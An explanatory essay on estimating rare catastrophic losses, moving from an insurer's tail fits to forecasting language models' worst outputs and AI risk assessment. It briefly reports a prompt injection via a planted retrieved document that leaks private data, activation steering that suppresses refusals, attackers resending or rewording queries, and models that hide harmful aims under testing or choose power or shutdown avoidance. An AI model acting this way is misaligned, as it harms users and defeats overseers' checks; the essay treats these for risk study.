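The forecaster chooses a threshold and keeps only the losses above it. She fits a curve to those losses and uses it to estimate the chance that a loss above the threshold also exceeds some much larger amount. Multiplying that chance by the number of losses above the threshold per year gives the yearly rate of losses above the larger amount. When such losses are rare, this rate is almost the same as the probability of at least one in a year.

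For most of the distributions that statisticians use, values above a high enough threshold roughly follow one family of curves, the generalized Pareto distribution, whatever the smaller values look like. It gives the chance that a loss *X* exceeds *x*, if it has already exceeded *u*, as

P(*X* > *x*) = (1 + ξ(*x* − *u*)/β)^(−1/ξ).

The scale, β, is in dollars and sets the typical size of the excess. The shape, ξ, determines how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger, and a forecast far beyond the data depends mostly on it.

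If ξ is negative, there is a largest possible loss, and the chance of exceeding it is zero. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−(*x* − *u*)/β), and every extra β dollars divides the chance by about 2.7. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy, and for very large losses, each doubling of the loss divides the chance by roughly the same factor. That factor is smaller when ξ is larger.

The underwriter's losses average $50 million, which is $40 million above her threshold. With ξ at zero and β at $40 million, an incident has a 1 in 56 billion chance of costing more than $1 billion. Its chance of costing more than $100 billion has over a thousand zeros after the decimal point. A forecaster who picked this curve would effectively be forecasting zero, though her forecast would appear to rest on statistics.

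A low threshold keeps plenty of data, but most of it comes from ordinary incidents, which may follow a different pattern from the largest ones. Raising the threshold enough to keep only losses that resemble the largest ones may leave very few to work with.

### Three tails for one record

If β equals ξ × *u*, the formula reduces to the simple Pareto distribution,

P(*X* > *x*) = (*u*/*x*)^α,

where α is 1/ξ, so a smaller α means a heavier tail. With α = 1, losses ten times as large are a tenth as common. With α = 0.7 they are a fifth as common, and with α = 1.5 about a thirtieth.

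For the underwriter, *u* is $10 million and four losses a year exceed it. A $100 billion loss is 10,000 times the threshold, so with α = 1 the yearly chance of such a loss is 4 × 1/10,000, or 0.04%. The table shows the results for all three values of α, counting each loss above $100 billion as exactly $100 billion.

| α | Chance that 20 incidents include none above $1 billion | Yearly chance of a loss above $100 billion | Expected yearly cost of such losses |
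|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 44% | 0.63% | $630 million |
| 1 | 82% | 0.04% | $40 million |
| 1.5 | 98% | 0.0004% | $400,000 |

The highest of the three estimates is about 1,600 times the lowest, but the absence of losses above $1 billion does not rule out any of them. Even under the heaviest tail, a record with no losses that large would occur almost half the time.

Knowing the individual losses would narrow the range less than she might hope. The standard estimate of α is the number of losses divided by the sum of ln(loss/*u*). If 20 losses give an estimate of exactly 1, the 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 1.5, which covers nearly the whole table. This interval also assumes that the losses follow a Pareto distribution, which 20 data points can't establish.

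If the tail is heavy, choosing the α whose average matches her short record will usually make the yearly chance too low, because the rare losses that would raise the average haven't happened yet. The average of a Pareto distribution is α*u*/(α − 1) when α is above 1, so an average of $50 million implies α = 1.25 and a yearly chance of 0.004%. With α at 1 or below, the distribution has no finite average. Real losses have a limit, so such a tail must end somewhere, but it could end well above $100 billion.

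It is better to keep all three values and weight them. If she starts with equal confidence in each and then adjusts for how well each one fits the absence of losses above $1 billion, the weights become 20%, 36% and 44%. The combined yearly chance is 0.14%, and almost nine-tenths of it comes from α = 0.7, the value with the smallest weight. Under the narrow rule, a forecaster would probably choose the steepest tail because no large loss has occurred, and would therefore leave out nearly all of the risk.

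### Six centuries of conflict deaths

The choice of curve matters just as much with a far longer record. *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* (2024), an Effective Altruism Forum post that has not been peer reviewed, uses the share of the world's population that died in conflicts each year from 1400 to 2000.

The post's author had to correct the data for missing deaths before fitting anything. Peter Brecke, who compiled the data, guessed that they include only 3% to 5% of conflict deaths in 1400 but nearly all of them by 1900, and called this little better than a wild guess. After the correction, the worst years fell in the Thirty Years' War of 1618 to 1648 rather than the two world wars, but still no year's deaths exceeded 1% of the world's population.

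The author fitted 111 types of distribution to the worst tenth of the years and used each to calculate the yearly chance of a conflict that kills everyone.

| Distribution | Deaths above 1% of humanity | Above 10% | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto | 0.64% | about 0 | 0 |
| Generalized Pareto | 1.84% | 0.25% | 0.035% |
| Median of all types | 0.52% | 0 | 0 |
| Mean of all types | 1.35% | 0.70% | 0.59% |
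| 95th percentile of all types | 7.17% | 5.89% | 4.92% |

The first column gives probabilities at the edge of the data, where the estimates differ by a factor of about 14. At the far end, they range from zero to nearly 5% a year. Humanity's survival from 1400 to 2000 rules out the top figure, which would have made the chance of surviving less than one in ten trillion, but not the generalized Pareto figure of 0.035%, which would have made it about 81%. Measures of fit don't show which estimate is right either. The generalized Pareto scored slightly better than the Pareto on one measure, but the author thought it matched the data much less well on a graph.

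Moving the threshold changes the estimate even more. When the author fitted a Pareto tail to roughly the worst half of the years, the yearly chance of extinction was about 0.01%. It was about 0.001% with the threshold set at deaths of 0.1% of humanity, and about nine in a trillion with only the 32 worst years. The highest of these estimates is more than ten million times the lowest, although all three use the same family of curves.

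The author trusts the last figure most because it uses the part of the record closest to extinction, where frequency falls much faster as death tolls rise. That is a fair reason to prefer a high threshold, but the fit must still be extended from death tolls below 1% of humanity to 100%, and nuclear weapons existed for less than a tenth of the period. The author answers that weapons improved throughout the six centuries and that only extraordinary evidence could raise the estimate by so many orders of magnitude.

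This applies a conservative rule to the tail of a distribution, so the estimate is only as good as the assumption that future wars resemble past ones. Under the broad rule, the forecaster would also use what people know about nuclear weapons. The author has tried this too, and put the yearly chance of extinction from nuclear war at about one in two billion. The philosopher Toby Ord's figure, as the author understands it, is about 9,000 times higher.

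### Forecasting a language model's worst answers

A company testing a language model can generate more data whenever it wants, while an underwriter has to wait for more incidents. The company's difficulty is that a test may use a thousand queries and the public will send billions.

Most tests record only whether the model gave a harmful answer, and for a good model they record none. Asking the same question many times reveals more. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small open models, without using tricks to get round their safeguards. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it answered each request 10,000 times, with some randomness, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the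 share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

Each query therefore has its own probability of producing a harmful answer, often tiny but above zero. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities as the underwriter uses the sizes of her losses. They convert each probability *p* into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises. Extreme value theory suggests that, among the highest scores,

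ln(share of queries that score above ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*.

This is a straight line, so they fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to rarer queries. Along the line, −ln *p* for the riskiest query shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In this invented example, the first two rows come from a test and the last two are forecasts.

| Number of queries | −ln *p* for the riskiest | Chance that it produces a harmful answer |
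|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2.1% |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance, and the researchers used small samples of these to forecast how risky the riskiest query in a larger sample would be. When they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of sample sizes, 72% were that close. The average miss was a factor of about 50, so a minority of the forecasts must have been far off.

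A log-normal curve fitted to all the scores, instead of only the highest, did worse. It missed by a factor of about 250 on average, and its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail method. The gap was wider for forecasts of how often queries would pass a set danger level that none, or almost none, had reached in the test. The tail method missed these by a factor of about six or seven, and the log-normal curve by a factor of 2,000 or more. This difference is a good reason to discard the ordinary cases before fitting.

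Most of these tests measured the chance of one particular sentence or keyword, which takes little compute. Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test in which they had Claude 3.5 Haiku write full answers and checked each one for a key term. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the riskiest query's probability would exceed one half. The method also worked fairly well for misaligned actions, such as a model choosing to gain power or avoid a shutdown, although those tests used multiple-choice questions, which may be weak evidence of how a model would really act.

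A product can be risky even when each query carries little risk. A million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, produce one such answer a day on average. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk, and their forecasts from 1,000 queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

### When the sample lacks the dangerous kind

Extending the line works only if the riskiest queries in use are more extreme examples of the ones in the test. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, examine what happens when they are not. They separate the forecast's error into random noise, error from a bend in the tail, and error from a rare, risky kind of input that appears in use but not in the test. Noise tends to make the forecast slightly too high, a bend can raise or lower it, and a missing kind of input always lowers it.

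For real user messages that a public data set marks as toxic, researchers forecast the highest chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. Their forecasts were too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

Better statistics can't make forecasts of a model's behaviour on rare inputs reliable if its behaviour on common inputs reveals little about it. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small group that represents testing and a large group that represents real use. They forecast the large group's worst scores from the small group and adjust the model to reduce the forecast error.

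In one experiment, a language model had to keep a password secret. A small group of 44 prompts usually contained none of the most dangerous attacks, while a large group of 891 usually contained at least one. Training cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold on passwords not used in training, compared with less than sixfold for training that only reduced the risk. In a second experiment, an agent crossed a grid that occasionally contained many traps. The error fell 14-fold, about the same as when the agent was trained only to do better.

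Making a model more predictable doesn't necessarily make it safer. An early version of the training improved the password forecasts but raised the highest chance of a leak from about 11% to over 50%, since training can make a forecast more accurate by raising the actual risk to match it. The main version blocks adjustments that would directly raise a risk score, and it lowered the highest chance of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude. On the toxic messages, a version that changed the models as little as possible reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2.

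However, the training needs examples of the rare inputs. Schwarzer and Niekum tested only the kinds of input they had trained on, with models of up to 8 billion parameters. A developer could use the method for known attacks that rarely appear in a small test, but it offers little help with attacks nobody has thought of.

The underwriter's estimate could be far too low if her data lack one kind of incident. Suppose one AI incident in 500 is a fault in a system that hundreds of companies share, and half of those faults cost more than $100 billion. There is a 96% chance that her 20 incidents include no such fault. If the ordinary incidents follow a Pareto tail with α = 1.5, she will estimate the annual chance of a loss above $100 billion at 0.0004%. At four incidents a year, the shared-system faults alone would put the true figure at 4 × 1/500 × 1/2, or 0.4%, which is a thousand times higher.

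### Estimating failures that no test has produced

When a failure is rare enough, even billions of random tests may not produce it. An established remedy is importance sampling, in which a tester makes the failure more common in the tests and then corrects the estimate for that change.

A tester can estimate the chance of ten heads in a row with a fair coin by tossing a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. She will see ten heads in about 35% of runs. Each such run is (0.5/0.9)¹⁰, or 0.0028, times as likely with a fair coin, so her estimate is 35% × 0.0028, or about 1 in 1,000, which is correct. This takes only a few dozen runs, instead of the thousands she would need with a fair coin.

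Angell and colleagues apply this to harmful answers. They add a signal to a model's internal activity that makes it less likely to refuse, sample answers from the altered model, and weight each one by how likely the original model was to write it. They can estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling.

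Importance sampling still requires testers to find inputs that cause the failure. The Alignment Research Center, a group that works on the theory of AI safety, argues in *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* that testers should also learn to estimate a failure's probability without finding any such input. The group is particularly worried about a model that hides harmful aims whenever it suspects a test. Such a model might reveal its aims so rarely that no tester would ever see it happen, but it would still be far more likely than an honest model to cause a catastrophe.

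The group's example is a detector that flags an action as catastrophic only if 20 internal measurements are all too high at once. If each is too high 1% of the time, and they vary independently, the probability of a flag is (1/100)²⁰, or 10^−40. Nobody could find such an event by sampling, but the tester can calculate its probability from how often each measurement is too high, which is easy to observe.

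The estimate's weak point is its assumption that the 20 measurements are independent. If one hidden cause drives them all, they will all be too high at once, and the probability could be as high as 1%. The group proposes modelling how activity passes through the network layer by layer, which should capture some of the dependence between measurements. It acknowledges that its methods did not outperform importance sampling in its experiments, and that no one yet knows how to build a reliable detector of catastrophic actions.

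In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2025) compared methods for estimating how often a small model's top choice for the next token (a word or part of a word) would be one particular rare token, given random inputs. They found the true frequencies by running the model on more than four billion random inputs for each of eight types of text. Importance sampling gave the closest estimates. Extrapolation from the model's internal activity was less accurate but still beat ordinary sampling.

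That ranking depends partly on how one grades the estimates. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) revisited the task using models of one, two and four layers and outputs with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often found no input that produced the output, so its estimate was zero. Wu and Hilton had dealt with such estimates by adjusting every method's results using the true probabilities, which a real-world tester wouldn't have.

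Wu and Hilton's main extrapolation method avoids estimates of zero by splitting each recorded internal state into two parts and recombining them. A thousand recorded states give a million combinations, some of which produce the rare output. But the method treats the two parts as independent, though they aren't quite, and its estimates were too high, especially for the rarest outputs.

Parulekar and Liu's method starts with ordinary internal states, keeps those closest to producing the rare output, makes varied copies of them and repeats. It then multiplies together the chances of passing each stage, as the underwriter did with the steps on her ladder of losses. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method did best on two of the three models and roughly tied on the third. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the older method did better because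 its estimates were too high. Overestimating may be the better mistake for a developer deciding whether to release a model that could help someone make a weapon.

### Clusters, attackers and thresholds

The standard fit treats each loss as an independent draw from the tail. If the underwriter's 20 incidents came from five faults, each causing similar losses at four companies, she would have closer to five observations than 20. The 95% interval for α would widen from 0.6–1.5 to roughly 0.3–2.0. Incidents at different companies may also become more likely to share a cause as more companies depend on the same few models.

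The forecasts of Jones and colleagues assume that queries in use resemble the test queries and that nobody adapts to the model's answers. Attackers deliberately violate these assumptions. An attacker who finds a query with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success can send it 10,000 times, which gives a 63% chance of at least one success if nothing blocks the attempts. Attackers can also reword queries. Angell and colleagues found that even ordinary rewrites, not meant to defeat the safeguards, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. They could still forecast average and worst-case risk on new queries from a sample, but a sample of past queries can't represent the ones an attacker will write after seeing which fail.

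Misuse losses in the insurance record may also lack a stable tail, because a criminal who can choose between a small firm and a payment network may choose the network, whereas a fault affects whichever company has it. This is another reason for the underwriter to separate accidents from misuse, although with 20 incidents she has very little data for either.

Losses can also jump when conditions pass a critical point. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, models this with a single quantity *c* that fluctuates at random, such as the computing power behind a system or the intensity of attacks on it. Below a critical value *c*\*, the system stays in a safe state and the loss is zero. Above it, the system moves abruptly to another state, and in the main example the loss grows as a power, *k*, of the distance past the critical value. The chance that a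 loss *Y* exceeds a large amount *y* is then

P(*Y* > *y*) = P(*c* > *c*\* + *C* × *y*^(1/*k*)),

where *C* is a constant. A forecaster who knew how *c* varies could therefore estimate the chance of a disaster without having seen one.

Perrier shows that losses past the threshold can follow a generalized Pareto tail, but the threshold alone doesn't make the tail heavy. With the formula above, very large losses are common enough for a Pareto tail only if very large values of *c* are also common enough. The model is simple and not supported by data, and Perrier marked the paper as under peer review. The paper doesn't show that AI systems have such thresholds.

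Even so, it describes a case in which small losses would badly mislead the underwriter. Suppose that the remaining banks can take over during a failure if fewer than half of a country's banks use the same AI system for payments, but not if more than half do. Failures when 20%, 30% or 40% of banks use the system might each cost tens of millions of dollars. She could fit a Pareto tail well to those losses, but it would contain no sign that the share of banks using the system was approaching one half. She would learn more from knowing how many banks used the system than from another five years of small losses.

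## Building an estimate from causal steps

The underwriter can't learn from a list of past losses that a payment system has become dangerous, but the engineers who run it could explain how it would fail. She can turn their knowledge into a probability by breaking the disaster into steps. Her record contains no $100 billion loss, but some of the steps have their own records, because software updates go wrong every year and banks test their backups. This is probably the fullest use of the broad rule, because the forecaster needs everything people know about how the harm would happen. However, she can also make new mistakes when she combines the steps.

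### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree traces what could follow after something goes wrong, and nuclear regulators use it to analyze near misses. A fault tree starts from a disaster and traces back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), analysts first used both on a large scale in the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975.

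Suppose, with invented numbers, that most banks share one AI payment system and that its supplier writes a faulty update once every five years, or 0.2 times a year. Tests miss one faulty update in ten. When an update gets through, the banks' backups fail one time in ten. When the backups fail, there is a 1 in 20 chance that the remaining banks can't take over the payments.

| How it ends | Calculation | Times a year |
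|---|---|---|
| Tests catch the fault | 0.2 × 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Backups work | 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.9 | 0.018 |
| Other banks take over | 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.95 | 0.0019 |
| Payments stop across the country | 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.05 | 0.0001 |

If only the last outcome costs $100 billion, the yearly chance of a loss that large is 1 in 10,000. The four rates add up to 0.2 because every faulty update ends in one of the four outcomes.

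The underwriter could replace her guess about the backups with a fault tree, whose branches meet at "gates". At an AND gate, all the causes must occur together, so she multiplies their probabilities if they are independent. At an OR gate, any one cause is enough. Suppose the backups fail if they run on the same faulty software (6%) or if nobody starts them in time. The second failure happens only if the night shift has no trained person (20%) and the engineer on call doesn't answer (20%), so its probability is 4%. The chance that the backups fail is then 1 − 0.94 × 0.96, or 9.8%. The tree also shows that the shared software is the only cause that can disable the backups by itself. Moving them to different software would cut the figure to 4%.

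These diagrams work best when engineers can list in advance how a machine might fail. Jackson and colleagues doubt that anyone can do this for a language model, because it works in open-ended settings, its mistakes are hard to spot and its decision process is opaque. Engineers also lack failure rates for the parts of a neural network like those they can look up for a pump.

### A risk assessment framework for AI

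Nuclear engineers call this kind of analysis probabilistic risk assessment. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) turned it into a procedure for general-purpose AI systems, which assessors follow in a spreadsheet. They favoured breadth over depth because they would rather have "a mediocre answer to the right question" than an excellent answer to the wrong one. Before starting, assessors describe the system and its safeguards, decide whether to include later versions, and choose a time period, such as one year or five.

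They then look for hazards in four groups of features: the system's capabilities, its knowledge of sensitive subjects, its tools and access, and the parts of society it could harm. For each feature, they imagine the highest level it could plausibly reach while the others stay fixed. For a payment agent, they might ask what could happen if it became far better at planning but had the same access to accounts. This exercise is useful for people who tend to picture only today's AI, as forecasters do under the narrow rule.

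For each feature, the assessors consider harm from competence as well as incompetence. An AI system could cause harm by doing something its developer didn't want, such as inventing an effective new fraud, or by failing at a task its developer did want done, such as estimating a bank's reserves. Wisakanto and colleagues expect competence to cause the larger harms. Ordinary tests are also more likely to miss these harms, since most tests measure failure at a set task. Some of the most worrying cases involve both, such as a system that plans very well but doesn't understand the side effects of its plan. Assessors with more time also examine pairs of features, because a system that knows a lot about hacking is much more dangerous when it also has privileged access to a network.

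Next, the assessors trace a pathway from each hazard to a harm, working forward from the system and backward from the damage. In one example, an attacker plants a document in the files an AI system searches for facts. The system later retrieves the document while answering a routine question, follows its hidden instruction and sends private data to the attacker. The assessors can also consult a list of ways harm spreads, such as many organisations adopting similar models and so making the same mistake.

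They then give each scenario a severity level. The table shows the minimum number of deaths for each level, though a scenario can also qualify based on damage or other harms.

| Severity | Deaths, at least | An example from the framework |
|---|---|---|
| 1, marginal but non-trivial | 1 | A bad multi-car crash |
| 2, tragic | 20 | A plane crash |
| 3, severe | 700 | The 9/11 attacks |
| 4, devastating | 40,000 | The Iraq War |
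| 5, extreme | 3.5 million | The Second World War |
| 6, globally catastrophic | 500 million | A third world war |

The likelihood levels mostly cover a factor of ten each, starting with 1 in 1 to 1 in 10 at the top. To choose one, the assessors break the scenario into steps, for example

P(harm) = P(the ability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm follows, if someone misuses it).

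Assessors can use test results to estimate the probability of individual steps. If testers got past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, that is partial evidence of how likely an attacker is to get past it, and the assessors adjust for how closely the test resembles the scenario.

Wide probability bands help forecasters avoid false precision, but they can hide differences that matter to an insurer. Yearly chances of 1 in 900 and 1 in 110 fall in the same band, though the expected loss is about eight times as high at 1 in 110.

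For every scenario, the assessors record their assumptions, the quality of their evidence, their likely biases and how much the result would change if an important assumption were wrong. Team members first make their own estimates, then compare their reasons wherever the estimates differ widely. If they still disagree, the team keeps the highest well-justified estimate. Wisakanto and colleagues chose this rule to avoid underestimating risks, so an underwriter who wants a fair price should look at the individual estimates too.

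Finally, the spreadsheet converts each pair of severity and likelihood levels into a risk level from 0 to 9. A summary "report card" then gives the highest level in each group of features and the highest overall. Using the highest level prevents dozens of minor scenarios from diluting a serious one, as they would in an average, but it doesn't provide the total that the underwriter needs.

Wisakanto and colleagues accept that two teams may get different results, that assessors may rely too much on the printed examples, and that nobody can properly validate estimates of events that have never happened. They describe the spreadsheet as an early version in initial user testing.

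### Multiplying and adding

Suppose the assessors find 30 independent pathways to a $100 billion loss, each with a yearly chance of 0.1%. The chance that at least one happens in a given year is 1 − 0.999³⁰, or about 3%. On the report card, 30 such pathways look no worse than one, although a second output counts the scenarios at each level. A forecaster who dismisses each pathway as negligible also misses this combined 3% risk. But if the pathways overlap, as the risks in the MIT study did, this calculation will overstate the combined risk.

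Multiplying the probabilities of the steps can make the estimate far too low, because people often judge each step separately. Each probability should be the chance of that step given that all the earlier ones have happened. Suppose an AI agent has to get past the controls at five banks, and it has a 30% chance at any one of them considered alone. Multiplying those chances gives 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. But if the controls are similar, an agent that beats the first bank's will probably beat the others too. With an 80% chance at each later bank, the result is 0.3 × 0.8⁴, or 12%, which is about 50 times as high.

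A forecaster can make almost anything look unlikely by splitting it into enough steps. Ten steps at 80% each multiply to 11%. That result is correct if each 80% is right, but people are often reluctant to write 99%, even for a step that is nearly certain once the earlier ones have happened. It helps to describe a world in which the earlier steps have occurred before asking for the next step's probability. It also helps to look for other routes to the same harm before treating the product as the total probability.

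A third difficulty arises when the forecaster is unsure about the probabilities themselves. Suppose a disaster needs four steps, and for each one she thinks the true probability is equally likely to be 2% or 58%, an average of 30%. The table shows the result when the four uncertainties are independent.

| Steps at 58% | Chance of this case | Probability of the disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 16 | 0.00002% |
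| One | 4 in 16 | 0.0005% |
| Two | 6 in 16 | 0.013% |
| Three | 4 in 16 | 0.39% |
| Four | 1 in 16 | 11.3% |

The median probability is 0.013%, but the mean is 0.81%, about 60 times as high. The case in which all four steps are likely accounts for 87% of the mean.

The essay *Dissolving AI Risk* applied this reasoning to AI catastrophe and emphasised how low the median can be. Critics replied that a decision-maker should still care about the mean. They are right in the case of the underwriter, who may well live in one of the safer worlds but has to set a price before finding out. Her expected loss on a $100 billion event is $810 million a year using the mean probability and only about $13 million using the median. The median is still useful for estimating how dangerous the world most probably is.

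The uncertainties may also be linked. If one unknown fact, such as how well AI agents can deceive people, makes all four steps likely or all four unlikely, the mean rises to 5.7%.

### Writing scenarios and pricing them separately

A forecaster can add up only the pathways that someone has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a routine for finding more of them, based on an exercise that American insurers already do. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, insurers have to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. In one scenario, a car bomb spreads radioactive material through central Atlanta at 11 on a Tuesday morning, and the instructions specify the street corner and the wind direction. With these details, insurers can work out which customers are in the affected area and estimate the damage, lost business and medical claims.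 The exercise mainly concerns the size of the losses, not the likelihood of the attack.

Carpenter and colleagues want to do this repeatedly for AI and add probabilities. In each round, one group writes a detailed story of a single catastrophe, perhaps using a war game. A separate group of underwriters estimates how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost. The agency running the exercise multiplies the two figures, adds the result to the expected losses from earlier scenarios and real events, and publishes everything.

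Suppose the first five scenarios each have a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 and would cost $120 billion. Together they add $600 million a year to the $200 million from ordinary incidents. An analyst who takes no part in the exercise may still have thought of some of these disasters. If she accounts for a share π of the imagined risk, her estimate is too low by

(1 − π) × $600 million,

which is $450 million if π is a quarter.

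The writers and the underwriters work separately because a frightening story can make its subject seem more likely than it is. Carpenter and colleagues worry that an inflated estimate could lead a regulator to ban or delay a useful technology. Underwriters who had no part in writing the story can approach it sceptically and give it a probability close to zero. The separation probably also helps the writers, since they can describe an outlandish event without having to defend it as likely. Under a conservative rule, the lack of a precedent can then lower a scenario's estimated probability without preventing anyone from writing the scenario.

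Separating the underwriters from the writers achieves little if the underwriters are just as frightened. Carpenter and colleagues show that an inflated estimate does the most damage in the early rounds, when few others offset it. They also model mistakes about the size of a loss as noise that averages out to zero, but real underwriters could all err in the same direction, with no past catastrophe to correct them. Life-insurance underwriters have a poor record in experiments, so it is unclear how well underwriters would estimate these risks.

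It is also hard to know exactly which event the underwriters should assess. A bomb on that particular corner at that particular hour has almost no chance of happening, so they need to estimate the probability of all attacks roughly like it and decide how wide that group is. If two scenarios stand for overlapping groups, the agency will count some of the risk twice. Carpenter and colleagues leave open which details matter most for the estimate. They offer a proposal supported by a mathematical model rather than results, and suggest that the best way to test its value is to try it.

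### Weak data and linked steps

Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop of 22 experts to list what AI risk models can't yet do, and their first concern is gaps in the data. A benchmark can show that an AI system has an ability, but it is poor evidence of how often people will use that ability to do harm. Incident records seldom describe the AI's role, and databases of software flaws typically omit it even when other sources confirm it. Experts can fill some of the gaps, but they also need data to calibrate their judgements.

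One of the more developed methods starts with losses from past attacks that didn't use AI. Experts then use an AI system's score on a relevant test to estimate how the system would change the number of attackers, the chance that each step succeeds and the damage. When researchers applied this method to cyberattacks, they found that AI raised the risk across the types of attack they modelled, making some more feasible, some faster and some open to less skilled people. The method needs a baseline of attacks without AI, which will become harder to measure as criminals use AI routinely.

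Researchers also disagree about which kind of diagram to use. Some prefer event trees, while others prefer Bayesian networks, in which the probability of each event depends on the events that feed into it. If two teams model the same attack with different diagrams, their results may be difficult to compare. Bayesian networks also need many probabilities. An event with five yes-or-no causes needs 32, one for each combination of causes, and an event with ten needs 1,024. Standard Bayesian networks also can't represent feedback, such as attackers and defenders reacting to each other.

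Most current models treat their inputs as independent, an assumption that Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. Five inputs have ten pairs to check for links, and ten inputs have 45. Even a weak link can change the estimate a lot. Suppose two safeguards each fail one time in 100. If they are independent, both fail together one time in 10,000. But if one in ten of each safeguard's failures has a cause that disables both, such as a flaw in a model they share, they fail together about one time in 900.

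A causal model can still be useful before anyone trusts its final number. Jackson and colleagues point out that building one exposes assumptions, gaps in the evidence and the steps an attack depends on. A forecaster can then look for evidence about a particular step.

### A misuse pathway with published evidence

The best-studied misuse pathway is probably the use of AI to help cause an epidemic. In the Forecasting Research Institute's biorisk survey, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI met certain benchmarks, such as matching experts on a virology test. Both the experts and the superforecasters expected AI to take until at least 2030 to meet them. Work by the institute with SecureBio, a biosecurity group, indicated that AI had already met some of the benchmarks, so a forecaster can't assume that the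 1.5% estimate applies only to the distant future.

In the framework of Wisakanto and colleagues, an epidemic that kills 100,000 people has a severity of 4. The rise in its probability from 0.3% to 1.5% moves the epidemic up one likelihood level and increases its risk level from 6 to 7.

At its simplest, the pathway has four steps, each conditional on the ones before it.

| Step | Evidence that bears on it |
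|---|---|
| Someone sets out to cause an epidemic | Records of past plots and attacks |
| An AI model gives them useful advice | Tests of models and their safeguards |
| They succeed at the practical work | Trials with people in a laboratory |
| The disease kills more than 100,000 people | The history of epidemics and public health |

The benchmarks mostly concern the second step. For the third, a forecaster can use a randomised laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. They studied 153 novices and found that help from mid-2025 AI models gave no significant benefit. So a good score on a written test may not mean that a model can guide a beginner through practical work, where much depends on skill and practice.

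How far this should move the estimate depends on what the trial could have detected. Suppose 10% of novices succeed without AI and the trial had two groups of equal size.

| True effect of AI | Chance that the trial finds no significant difference |
|---|---|
| No effect (10% succeed) | 95% |
| Success doubles (20%) | About 60% |
| Success triples (30%) | About 12% |

If a forecaster initially thought that no effect and a doubling were equally likely, the trial should lower her probability of a doubling from 50% to just under 40%. If she instead thought that no effect and a tripling were equally likely, it should lower her probability of a tripling from 50% to about 11%. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large benefit but weak evidence against a moderate one.

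The trial also covers only novices. The experts' estimate rises by 1.2 percentage points when AI meets the benchmarks, and some of that increase presumably comes from people who already have training. Suppose novices account for half of the increase, or 0.6 points, and that their share falls in proportion to the chance that AI really helps them. The yearly risk then drops from 1.5% to about 1.4% if the question was whether success doubles, or to about 1.0% if it was whether success triples. A forecaster who attributes the whole increase to novices should give a lower estimate, between 0.6% and 1.2%.

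None of these calculations brings the estimate back to 0.3%. The reduction should be even smaller for newer models, because applying the trial's result to them assumes that they are no better at guiding a beginner than mid-2025 models were. The trial is still a good reason not to treat a benchmark score as a measure of what people can do with a model's advice.

The experts' estimates fell back close to 0.3% when they assumed both mandatory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material and safeguards on the AI models. These measures act on different parts of the pathway from the one tested in the trial, so evidence on whether they work or can be evaded could change the estimate more than another trial with novices.

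### When the model itself is wrong

A causal model may produce a tiny probability because the disaster really is that unlikely, or because its builders missed something. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg proposed a correction for the second possibility. It averages over the two cases:

P(disaster) = P(sound model) × P(disaster if sound) + P(flawed model) × P(disaster if flawed).

Suppose a model puts the chance of a disaster at one in a million, but there is a 0.1% chance that the model is flawed, in which case the chance of disaster is 1%. The overall chance of disaster is then 0.999 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.01, or about 1.1 in 100,000. That is 11 times the model's figure, and about nine-tenths of the total comes from the possibility that the model is flawed.

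The correction matters most when the model's result is very small. If the model had given 1%, the same allowance for error would have changed nothing. A flawed model can also overstate a risk. The fallback estimate of 1% is what the forecaster would believe if she had to discard the model, so she needs to get it from another source, such as a panel or a base rate.

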